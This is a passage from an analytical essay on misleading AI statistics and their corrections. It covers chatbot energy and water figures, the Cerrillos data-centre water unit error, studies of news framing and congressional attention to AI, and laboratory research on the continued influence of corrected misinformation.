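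They write that the articles with precise figures neither mentioned uncertainties nor cited sources. That is a little harsh on their own example, a Euronews article by Trindade Pereira (2025), which named EPRI. But EPRI's report itself repeated the figure, so a reporter could cite a source properly and still pass on the error. The search term also favours articles about single requests, so the 53% does not apply to all reporting on AI and energy.

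Epoch AI had already recalculated the figure early in 2025, starting from the amount of computation in a typical answer:

- An answer of 500 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 10¹⁴, operations.
- An Nvidia H100 chip could do that in about 0.1 seconds at its theoretical peak. At a more realistic 10% of peak, it takes about one second.
- The chip, with its share of the server and the building, draws about 1,050 watts. One second at 1,050 watts is roughly 0.3 Wh.

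This is a tenth of the old estimate and happens to match Google's 2009 figure for a search. It is still an estimate, because OpenAI had not published the size of its model, and other plausible assumptions gave values from 0.1 to 4 Wh. A request with a 200-page document attached could take almost 40 Wh.

The two rebuttals disagree about where the claim came from. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to Hennessy, who had no connection with OpenAI and no inside knowledge of ChatGPT, while Epoch AI traces it to SemiAnalysis. De Vries used both sources, so a rebuttal of one doesn't address the other.

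### What the companies disclosed

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote in parentheses that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water, roughly a third of a millilitre. He gave no method and did not define "average".

Two months later, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a figure and explained how it was measured. The researchers work at Google and used its internal power readings. They counted the energy used by the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, and idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, as well as the building's cooling and power losses. The median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water. A narrower count, like those in earlier studies, would have given 0.10 Wh.

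The median figures exclude training, users' own devices and the external networks that carry the prompts. The water figure covers only what evaporates in cooling the data centre, not what power stations use. The French company Mistral assessed its model's whole life cycle and reported 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer, about 170 times as much. A median also doesn't show how much the heaviest requests use, and these could account for much of the total.

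Google reported that energy per median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. If so, the median prompt took about 8 Wh in mid-2024, well above the 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT that critics were calling exaggerated. The two systems differ, but this suggests the 3 Wh estimate was more reasonable for its time than the corrections imply. Some of the error came from the original assumptions, and some from quoting a 2023 estimate in 2025.

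Specialists did switch to the new figures. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2026), the IEA, which AFP had credited with the tenfold comparison, quoted Altman's and Google's numbers in its 2026 report. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) multiplies 0.3 Wh per query by 2.5 billion daily queries to get 750 megawatt-hours a day. *Joule*, the journal that had published de Vries, also published *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study by Microsoft researchers. In it, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues argue that public estimates often overlook how efficient large systems are.

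News coverage is harder to judge because nobody seems to have repeated the count of 100 articles, so we can't tell how far the 53% has fallen. CBS News reported both companies' figures when Google's paper came out. ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* treated the tenfold ratio as an early report that Altman had superseded, but misplaced a decimal point and gave his figure as 0.034 Wh. The tenfold comparison is also still online in a picture caption in Live Science's *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?*

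Some comparisons of chatbot and search energy use have updated only the chatbot figure. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compares 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query with 0.30 Wh for a search, a ratio of 1.4. The search figure appears to be Hölzle's from 2009. Google has since rebuilt its search engine around newer models, so the real ratio could be higher or lower.

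The replacement figures are also going out of date, because they describe text chat. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that making video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Ritchie calculates that someone who gives an AI agent 24 long tasks a day, at 100 Wh each, would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 7% of an average American's daily electricity use. A person who learned in 2025 that "a query uses almost nothing" and applied it to agents in 2026 would be making the same kind of mistake as the reporters who quoted de Vries.

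Text queries also explain little of AI's total electricity use. In a rough calculation that Ritchie takes from the IEA, 10 billion text queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year. That would be about 2% of the 155 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The companies have not published a breakdown of the rest. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the growth it projects to new uses such as agents.

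If the missing-data explanation was right, publishing the figures should have ended the dispute. It did for ordinary text queries, at least among people who follow the subject, but the argument then moved to what the companies still withhold. In May 2025, Luccioni and colleagues found that 84% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many language models, went to models whose developers had released neither environmental data nor anything outsiders could use to estimate it.

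### Five cars

The best-known figure about training AI models, as opposed to using them, is that training one emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, and Strubell later worked with Luccioni to trace its misuse.

The 2019 paper's estimates ranged from 26 pounds of carbon dioxide for training one model to 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many designs to find the best one. The larger figure is about 24,000 times the smaller and roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included. Researchers rarely run such searches, partly because they are so expensive and partly because others can reuse the results.

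Strubell and colleagues wrote for specialists who would know this. Then one of the team posted a table containing the five-cars estimate on Twitter. It spread widely, and MIT Technology Review put it in a headline about training "a single AI model". The paper's most extreme case came to be treated as typical. In the 2025 check of news articles, 9% still repeated the estimate.

But anyone who learned only that the five-cars estimate was exaggerated would now be wrong about the largest models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for training its Llama 3 family, over 40 times the estimate, and Google reported about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, more than four times the estimate. Training a small model still emits far less than the estimate. For the correction to stay accurate, it would have had to specify the model and procedure behind the number, and a short fact-check rarely has room for that.

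Inflated figures can also make the industry look good. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%. It goes back to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and did not publish a detailed calculation.

### A data centre in Cerrillos

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao told how residents of Cerrillos, a district on the edge of Santiago in Chile, fought a data centre that Google wanted to build there. The book stated that it could use over a thousand times as much water as the whole population of about 88,000. Its endnotes gave the arithmetic. Google's environmental filing allowed for 169 litres a second, and there are 31,536,000 seconds in a year:

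169 × 31,536,000 = 5,329,584,000 litres a year

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 = 1,045

The second line divides by the amount of water residents used in 2019. That figure came from the municipal water utility, SMAPA, in reply to a freedom of information request. The request asked for litres, but the utility answered in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. Residents therefore used about 5,097,947,000 litres, which makes the ratio 1.045.

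Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and describes himself as "just some guy" on this subject, found the error with a division that any reader could have done. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) divides 5,097,946 litres by 88,000 people and 365 days, which gives about 0.2 litres per person per day. Adults need to drink at least ten times that to survive. With the correct unit, cubic metres, the result is about 159 litres per person per day, close to the Chilean average. Four fact-checkers had worked on the book, which had been out for six months when Masley found the error.

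Masley guessed that Hao had mixed up the units. She replied under his post that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked SMAPA whether it had confused cubic metres with litres, but SMAPA never answered. They then asked Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story, who confirmed the figures, perhaps from the same document. After Masley's post, the collaborator tried again, and this time they established that the unit was wrong.

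On 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published the corrected arithmetic, took full responsibility and accepted that a sense check would have caught the mistake. In the new sentence she sent to her publisher, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She also changed a passage about AI's global water use. She had written that AI could *consume* 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, but the study behind the figure gave that range for *withdrawal*, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. The study's estimate for consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large. The next day Masley added a note to his post praising how she had handled the error.

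Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres, which is the most that Google could have drawn. Masley argues that data centres normally use far less than their permits allow. Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 20% of a permit for the same amount. Hao answers that there is no agreed way to reduce the figure for a data centre that has not been built, that she wrote "could use", and that companies sometimes ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise its limit at three Spanish data centres by 48%.

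Hao compares the data centre with the residents of Cerrillos, while Masley compares it with the whole municipal system, which serves some 650,000 people and sold about 54 billion litres of water in 2019.

| Water for the data centre | Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | Compared with the whole municipal system |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum: 5.33 billion litres a year | 105% | 10% |
| Masley's expected use: 1.39 billion litres a year | 27% | 3% |

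Each of these percentages is arithmetically correct, and a writer could honestly use any of them. (The 1.39 billion is Masley's estimate of 3.8 million litres a day multiplied by 365. His post has 1.77 billion, an error that weakens his own case.) Masley reached his headline claim, that the book was wrong by a factor of 4,500, by multiplying the unit error, which is certain, by the gap between permitted and expected use, which is a judgement. Hao accepted the unit error but rejected the second factor.

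### Why this correction succeeded

The error in Hao's book was easier to correct than the story about Facebook's chatbots, which lacked several things that helped in her case. Her number was plainly impossible, and the endnotes showed how she had got it. One person was responsible for the sentence and cared about getting it right, and a document could settle the matter. A true figure was also available to replace the false one, which critics of the statistic about failed AI pilots never had. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, test whether such replacements help.

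We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most, but the timing offers a clue. Before publication, Hao already had the document and the strange number, and her suspicion about the number was correct. But she had no answer from the utility, and she didn't resolve the question until someone challenged her in public. It may also have helped that the corrected sentence is still striking. Her account of Cerrillos holds at a ratio of 1.045, so she could correct the error and keep her argument.

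The 3 Wh claim had a replacement figure, but no one person was responsible for correcting it everywhere. De Vries had little to retract because his article accurately recorded his 2023 estimate, and dozens of outlets had published the claim themselves. Even Hao, who amended her own book, could not change the printed copies people already owned or her interview with Tech Policy Press, in which she had said that Google proposed to consume more than a thousand times what residents would.

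In Uruguay, the environment ministry kept the water figures for another proposed Google data centre confidential until a researcher, Daniel Pena, sued. He won in March 2023, and the ministry revealed a plan to draw two million gallons of drinking water a day. Protests followed during a drought, and late that year Google switched the design to waterless cooling and cut its size to a third. The drought and the protests may have influenced Google more than the disclosed figure did. Officials also resisted the disclosure that Masley's comparison with The Dalles depends on. The city fought The Oregonian newspaper in court for months to keep Google's water use secret, and WIRED reports that Google began publishing figures for its data centres after that case.

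### Is the water issue fake?

In a post whose title calls the AI water issue "fake", Masley calculates that all American data centres consumed about 0.2% of the country's freshwater in 2023, including the water that evaporates in generating their electricity. AI accounted for perhaps a fifth of that. He adds that data centres bring in far more tax per gallon of water than golf courses do.

Experts who spoke to WIRED agreed with part of this. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, said that water was not a nationwide crisis, but that building AI data centres where water is already short is "gonna be a big problem". Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher, doubted that data centres' water use should include the water used by power stations, since people rarely count it for other industries. But he said that each site needs its own assessment and that nobody can dismiss the issue in advance.

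The best objection to Masley's title is that a national percentage is no use to a town in a drought. He mostly concedes this. He writes that data centres need careful planning, that they can strain local systems as other industries do, and that he knows less about countries other than the United States. He found one American county, in Georgia, where a data centre had helped push up water costs. Chile has been in drought for nearly fifteen years, so a plan to use more water than all the residents of Cerrillos is serious even with the units corrected. Google halted that project in 2024, before Hao's book appeared, after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

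Masley's national figures are also less certain than they look. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) shows that study design choices can change an estimate for the United States about 24-fold. Masley has also had to add a note to a chart comparing data centres with other industries, because his source for steel had apparently mistaken water withdrawal for water consumption, the same mistake he had caught Hao making.

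Molly Taft, who wrote the WIRED article, thinks that many people who object to AI's water use object to AI itself, and would not mind if the same amount of water were used to make a T-shirt. She doesn't consider this unreasonable, given how much the industry is asking of everyone else. If she is right, a more accurate figure will not change their minds, because their objection was not based on the figure.

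Attention to data centres' water use has grown since Hao's correction of a prominent error. Masanet counts more than 24,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water in 2025, and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026. American lawmakers and officials have introduced over 120 policies on data centres' water use since January 2025. This growth doesn't show that the stories were wrong or the policies misguided, since companies were building data centres quickly and a story about water need not contain a false figure. The surveys discussed later are a better guide to what people believe.

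The most familiar water figure is that one chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says that the researcher who gave the Washington Post this figure no longer agrees with it, and that current models probably use about thirty times less. He says people were still quoting the figure in July 2026.

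## What news analyses show about coverage and its influence on policy

Content analyses cover thousands of articles at a time, so they can show what ordinary coverage of AI is like. The stories about Facebook's chatbots and ChatGPT's electricity use can't show this, because they are well documented for having gone wrong in memorable ways. Some researchers have also tested whether language from newspapers and social media later appears in Congress.

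### Agenda-setting and indexing

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They compared the answers with how much news coverage each issue received, and the two rankings were nearly identical. Their 1972 article, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, proposed that coverage influences which subjects people think are important, even if it doesn't change what they think about them. Later experiments, in which researchers altered the television news that people watched, supported this explanation over the possibility that editors might have been covering what voters already cared about.

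Other researchers then added a second level, in which coverage also influences which *aspects* of a subject people think are important. News can make people pay attention to AI and can also make them think of it mainly as a contest with China.

In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett argued that mainstream American reporters match the range of opinions they print to the range of views among officials, which he called *indexing*. His example was the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The newspaper printed many critical opinions while Congress was resisting the president over the funding, and far fewer once that resistance collapsed.

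The two theories lead to different predictions about a rebuttal from outside government. Agenda-setting implies that an article arguing that there is no AI arms race still keeps the arms race in readers' minds, though it may do some good if it also gives them another aspect of AI to think about, such as accidents. Indexing implies that the quality of the rebuttal hardly matters. Reporters will mostly ignore it while officials agree with one another, and will start calling its author once officials disagree.

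Indexing, the theory that news coverage reflects the range of debate among officials, fits the cases so far. Officials of both parties have used the race framing since 2017, and the rebuttals have changed little in Washington. Neither party had a position on whether LaMDA was a person, so reporters could quote any researcher, and corrections appeared within days. But reporters may also defer to experts more readily on technical questions than on political ones. A better test would be to count how often stories about the AI race quoted outside critics before and after officials began to disagree about selling chips to China.

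### Coverage before 2025

*The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published since 2020. AI was a minor subject until about 2015, when coverage rose sharply. It rose again after the release of ChatGPT, and two of the studies found about six times as many articles in the six months after the release as in the six months before. Most of the studies described coverage as positive or even promotional, and found more criticism as the technology spread. *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News* analyzed 24,827 articles on generative AI from 2018 to 2023 and also found them mostly neutral to positive.

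Even researchers can distort a finding when they retell it. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times. They reported that optimism had consistently outweighed pessimism. Some specific worries had grown, such as losing control of AI, but so had hopes for its use in healthcare. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarizes the study as showing a shift from largely optimistic to more critical coverage. Anthis and colleagues, who also cite the study, mention both the worries and the hopes.

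### Whether journalists hype AI

Recent studies of leading newspapers mostly find that journalists don't hype AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculation about the future. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães still argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of big technology companies, and that the papers should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

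A broader sample looks more enthusiastic. Carma, a media monitoring company, examined 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 2025 and classed 57% as positive. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma's study is commercial, but academics have also found that many journalists rely on industry sources. *Disappointment or hype?* reports a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The vendors may not have caused that tone, however, because articles about product launches tend to be positive anyway and may quote only the vendor.

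If company leaders are the main sources on AI, indexing may need an amendment, because an outsider's rebuttal would have to wait for *companies* to disagree. Sanguinetti describes a Canadian study that called AI coverage "primarily business news" and argued that journalists had frozen debate on the most controversial questions by relying on a small group of industry experts and institutions. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about the race since 2018, but Trump gave his public reply in September 2026, a day after the head of a leading AI company called for a slowdown. That is only one case, and it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which gave everyone a new reason to talk about the risks.

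Tone is also a poor measure of hype, because an enthusiastic article can be accurate and a frightening one can exaggerate what AI can do. All three newspapers that Magalhães and Smit studied compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and these comparisons are negative but still suggest enormous power. To measure hype, a researcher would have to check what each article said AI could do against what AI could actually do, which takes much longer than rating tone. The result would also depend on the date of the check, because some predictions that sounded absurd in 2023 looked modest by the end of 2026.

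### Whether the North American press is biased against AI

In 2025, Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues published *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)*, one of the largest international comparisons, which covers 12 countries. In Sanguinetti's summary, newspapers in the global North were mostly negative about AI, and their negative coverage was associated with regulation, ethics and jobs. Newspapers in the global South were more positive and presented AI as an innovation that could solve problems in areas such as health. Ittefaq and colleagues attribute the difference to journalistic culture. They describe Western media as focused on individuals and data privacy, and Southeast Asian media as more concerned with community and development.

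Other comparisons reach similar results but explain them differently. A 2023 study found that newspapers in India and China were more confident about AI than British ones, and attributed this to national politics and priorities. Bárbara Mota also found differences between North and South in 6,829 articles published by twelve major newspapers between 2010 and 2024 (Freie Universität Berlin, 2026).

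These studies compare coverage of AI in different places, but they don't compare it with coverage of other subjects. They therefore can't show whether a newspaper that covers AI negatively covers everything negatively.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used a language model to help identify 8,924 articles that were mainly about AI. For comparison, they added 1,000 articles from each region that their search had found but that were not mainly about AI, for a total of 12,924. Two language models then stated the moral of each story in a sentence, reduced it to one to three keywords, and rated the article's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative.

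Piper and Pearman counted an AI article as cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "ethics" and "privacy". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to be cautionary. When they took sentiment into account, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They repeated the analysis leaving out one newspaper at a time, and the gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so no single newspaper was responsible for it.

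Invented numbers show how a gap can shrink like this. Suppose two regions each publish 1,000 articles about AI.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautionary among negative articles | 255 of 300 (85%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Cautionary among other articles | 245 of 700 (35%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Cautionary among all articles | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

Overall, the share of articles that carry a warning is 15 points higher in Region A, but the gap is only 5 points among negative articles and among the others. The remaining 10 points arise because Region A publishes three times as many negative articles, which usually carry a warning in any region.

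Piper and Pearman think that North American news is negative in general, and their comparison articles seem to confirm it. Their model gave a 33.1% chance that a North American article about AI was negative, and a 40.8% chance for a comparison article. In the other regions, the chances were 12.8–14.7% for AI articles and 14.9–24.5% for comparison articles. North American papers were therefore slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects. If the Wall Street Journal covers AI more negatively than China Daily does, the difference may reflect American journalists' usual style rather than their opinion of AI.

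The problem is that both versions of the sentiment prompt asked the language models how the story portrays *AI*, rather than about its general tone. Journalists with an unusual fear of AI would write more stories that portray it badly, so adjusting for that portrayal removes part of the concern that Piper and Pearman wanted to isolate. In the comparison articles, AI was a side issue or missing altogether (a search for "AI" also finds Air India), so it is unclear what the models were rating. They may have rated the overall tone, in which case the argument would still hold, but the prompts don't show whether they did.

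The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 therefore shows that most of the extra caution comes with negative portrayals of AI. It is still unclear whether those portrayals come from general negativity, and finding out would require rating the overall tone of articles unrelated to AI. The keyword list is also broad. It includes "trust" and "security", so an article praising a new chip's security could count as cautionary.

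Showing that coverage is biased also requires a standard of accurate coverage, which a comparison between regions doesn't provide. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, the cautionary newspapers are the accurate ones. The optimistic newspapers aren't a neutral baseline either. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study that found almost no warnings about AI's risks in state-aligned Chinese media.

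### The building blocks of a framing

From each newspaper article, Anthis and colleagues kept only the text within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot", about 84 words on average. They then represented every word as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. An algorithm looked for a limited set of basic vectors that could be added in different combinations to approximate the vector for every word. The researchers call these basic vectors "discourse atoms" and labelled each one by looking at the words nearest to it.

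One atom from the newspapers, labelled "China Rising", lies near the words "geopolitical" and "tightening". In the Twitter posts, "sentience" appeared in an atom labelled "Tech Leaders", next to the names of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the politician Andrew Yang. This suggests that people on Twitter often discussed machine sentience in the same contexts as famous men in technology. Celebrities may have helped spread the sentience framing, as happened with Moltbook when Musk announced the singularity.

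People can use the same atoms for opposite purposes. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, an entrepreneur might combine computer chips with talk of a fourth industrial revolution, while a critic might combine them with fear of environmental damage. If framings work like this, a correction breaks up one combination but leaves its atoms available for reuse. After experts had rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient, people could still use the vocabulary of machine minds to describe a strange post on Moltbook.

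Their interviews suggest another obstacle. The AI professionals they spoke to tended to stress either the moral benefits of AI or its moral risks, and seldom both. People who talk like that may see little value in being told that a claim is half right, even though many accurate corrections about AI have to take that form.

However, an atom shows which words tend to appear together, not what anyone asserted. An article arguing that China isn't racing would use much the same words as one arguing that it is. Anthis and colleagues also chose the labels themselves, and the newspaper articles they studied end in June 2024.

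### Which dangers get attention

Second-level agenda-setting concerns which aspects of a subject get attention, and two studies have measured this for AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to list every harm the articles mentioned, 47,731 in total. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks, such as human extinction, came fifth of six, and environmental risks came last.

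So in those years talk of extinction had not displaced coverage of more immediate harms, at least by volume. But this count gives a passing mention as much weight as the main subject of a front-page story. The researchers could also download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so the sample favours free news sites.

The finding that the environment ranks last is probably out of date. Masanet's count of stories about data centres and water suggests that news coverage has changed a lot since 2024. This is a reason for caution with every study in this field, since most of the articles researchers have analysed so far predate the events people now argue about.

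In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers compared American outlets by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harms. Corrections would need to appear in the outlets that carried the original claim. If a debunked figure on water use had circulated mainly in left-leaning outlets, for example, a fact-check in a conservative paper would reach few of the people who had seen the figure.

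Neither study shows whether the harms were real or exaggerated. An article that repeated the false Cerrillos figure and one that gave the corrected figure would each add one environmental harm to the total.

### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined what happens to language after it appears in the news. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, all tweets about AI by members of Congress, and every New York Times article that mentioned artificial intelligence, from January 2017 to December 2019. He then searched them for words associated with three frames. The innovation frame is about economic growth, the ethics frame is about harms such as bias, and the competition frame is close to the race framing. A text counted as using a frame if it contained at least one matching word, and it could use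 several frames.

| | Public tweets | Tweets from Congress | New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total about AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 5,773 |
| Innovation frame | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics frame | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition frame | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because long articles are more likely to contain a matching word, so only the tweets can be compared with one another. Members of Congress used the competition frame about three times as often as the public did. Their use of it rose from almost nothing in 2017 to about a quarter of their AI tweets by the end of 2019, but their use of the ethics frame rose faster, to about half.

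These counts end before ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek, so they don't measure how often Congress used race language in 2025 or 2026.

Schiff wanted to know whether the public's attention comes before that of Congress. The test asks whether last week's tweets from the public help to predict this week's tweets from Congress, once the forecaster already knows what Congress has been tweeting. Here is an invented example:

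| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets (thousands) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tweets from Congress | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Congress sent six tweets in each of the two weeks before week 5, and also in each of the two weeks before week 6. A forecaster who looked only at Congress's past tweets therefore couldn't predict that it would send six in week 5 but eight in week 6. A forecaster who also looked at the public's tweets could, because they jumped in week 5 and Congress had followed such a jump before. These tests describe this by saying that the public *leads* Congress.

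Suppose companies released new products in weeks 1 and 5, and the public tweeted about them at once while congressional offices took a week to approve a message. The table would look the same, but Congress would have tweeted just as much if the public had said nothing. Congress could even be influencing the public. If a committee announces a hearing a week ahead, people may tweet about it before the committee's members do, and the public will appear to lead Congress even though Congress prompted the tweets.

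Schiff's version of this test looked back two weeks and included the public, Congress and the New York Times together. The public's attention to AI helped predict later attention in Congress, accounting for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress did not seem to lead the public. The pattern appeared for AI in general and for the innovation frame, but not for the ethics or competition frames. Schiff's result for AI was surprising because an earlier study of 100 policy topics found that the general public did not lead Congress.

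In a separate calculation, Schiff found that in weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI (one standard deviation more than usual), Congress sent 1.49 extra tweets, a rise of 22.4%. When Congress tweeted unusually often, the public's tweets rose by only 2.4%. Schiff takes this imbalance as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress, but the calculation compares tweets from the same week, so it can't show who tweeted first.

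The imbalance is also weaker evidence than it looks. When two series rise and fall together, the one that varies more in proportion to its size will show the larger percentage change, whichever is the cause. Congress sent only a handful of AI tweets a week, while the public sent over 31,000, so one or two more from Congress was a large percentage increase. The statistical significance of the link was almost identical in both directions (p = 0.003 and p = 0.002). The 22.4% rise also relies on a normal rate of 6.66 congressional tweets about AI a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.4 a week. The way Schiff prepared the data may explain the difference, but with the higher average the rise would be 16%.

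The two-week test avoids only some of these problems. To estimate the effects, Schiff had to assume an order in which the three groups react within a single week, and a different order can give a different answer. He writes that his methods can give only hints about causes, and that outside events could be driving both the public and Congress.

The important result for the race framing is that Congress's use of the competition frame grew without following either the public or the New York Times. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and geopolitical experts, which would fit the accounts of commissions and company leaders bringing the framing to Washington. But members of Congress posted only 187 tweets with the competition frame in three years, too few to detect anything except a strong effect. Schiff also had no data on experts, companies or lobbyists, so he could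 not check whether members were following them.

His "public" is also unusual. People who put #AI in a tweet in 2018 were often enthusiasts or had something to sell, which may be why they wrote so much about innovation and so little about ethics. A legislator who followed their lead was not necessarily responding to voters. Random assignment would resolve most of the doubts about cause. Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff used it in a separate experiment that sent emails to state legislators.

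### Corrections that nobody counted

None of these content analyses coded corrections alongside the claims they correct, and none of the 55 studies in Sanguinetti's review seems to have done so. The closest is the check of 100 articles about ChatGPT's energy use, which recorded how many repeated the tenfold comparison and how many urged caution. It covered one claim at one point in time, so it could not show whether coverage changed after the claim was corrected.

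Without such a count, nobody can tell whether a correction has reached the second level, where coverage stops repeating the claim. Suppose 100 articles mention a false story in the month before a fact-check, and 80 of them repeat it unchallenged. The next month, only 50 articles mention it. If 40 of those repeat it unchallenged, the share is still 80%, and reporters have only lost interest. If only 10 do, the share has fallen to 20%, and reporters are covering the story differently. A keyword search would show the same fall, from 100 to 50, in both cases.

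The keyword problem is worst for the race framing, because its critics can hardly avoid the phrase "arms race". A word search like Schiff's would probably count Ó hÉigeartaigh's rebuttals as examples of the competition frame. If critics and supporters both published more, the total would rise and the framing would appear to be gaining support. CSET partly avoided this problem by separating criticism of the competition frame from uses of it to motivate change.

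Several studies in Sanguinetti's review found that newspapers describe AI in human terms, but the studies did not directly measure claims that AI is sentient. A headline can say that a program "learned" or "decided" something without claiming that the program is conscious, so the number of such headlines could rise while belief in conscious machines stayed rare in the press.

Coding corrections would be slower than counting words, but simple. For each article, a coder would record whether it contains a particular claim, whether it endorses or disputes the claim, and whether a correction had already appeared. Someone could then add the published rebuttals to a test like Schiff's to see whether they come before any change in what members of Congress say. This would not prove that the rebuttals caused the change, but it could show that they came too late to have caused it.

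## Laboratory experiments on correcting false beliefs

Psychologists use laboratory experiments to test directly whether corrections change people's minds, which even a complete count of corrections in the press would not show. Their best-known experiment is about a fire in a stationery warehouse rather than AI, and the participants had no reason to care how the fire started.

### The warehouse fire

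Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan published the standard version in 1994, adapting a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had used in 1988. Participants read a booklet of short reports, one to a page, without turning back:

1. An alarm call comes from the warehouse in the evening. A fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet.
2. A police investigator reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders.
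3. Firefighters describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.
4. A second message from the same investigator states that the closet had been empty.

Participants then write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and fill in a questionnaire. Some questions test memory of facts from the reports. Others require participants to infer things such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers count the answers that rely on paint, gas or careless storage. The last questions check whether participants noticed the correction. A control group reads from the start that the closet was empty.

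*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes an early run with 64 students. Those who read the claim and then the correction gave an average of about four answers consistent with paint and gas in the closet, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Yet more than 90% of the corrected students remembered the correction. They showed what is called the continued influence effect, because they knew the closet had been empty and still explained the explosions by its supposed contents.

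Some of these students read the correction immediately after the claim, before the reports had mentioned any smoke or explosions. Correcting the claim sooner didn't help, as these students gave 4.0 such answers, compared with 3.5 for students who read the correction six messages later. Earlier researchers had suspected that people draw conclusions from a claim before it is corrected and then fail to find and revise them all. These students had read almost nothing they could use the claim to explain before it was corrected, so they were probably using it to explain details they read after learning that it was false.

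In a later run with 61 students, some of whom never saw a correction, 64.5% referred to the paint or gas at least once without disputing it, but only 13.1% blamed it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Similarly, few people might tell a pollster that Facebook's chatbots had frightened their makers, even if the story still influenced how people explained the next strange chatbot.

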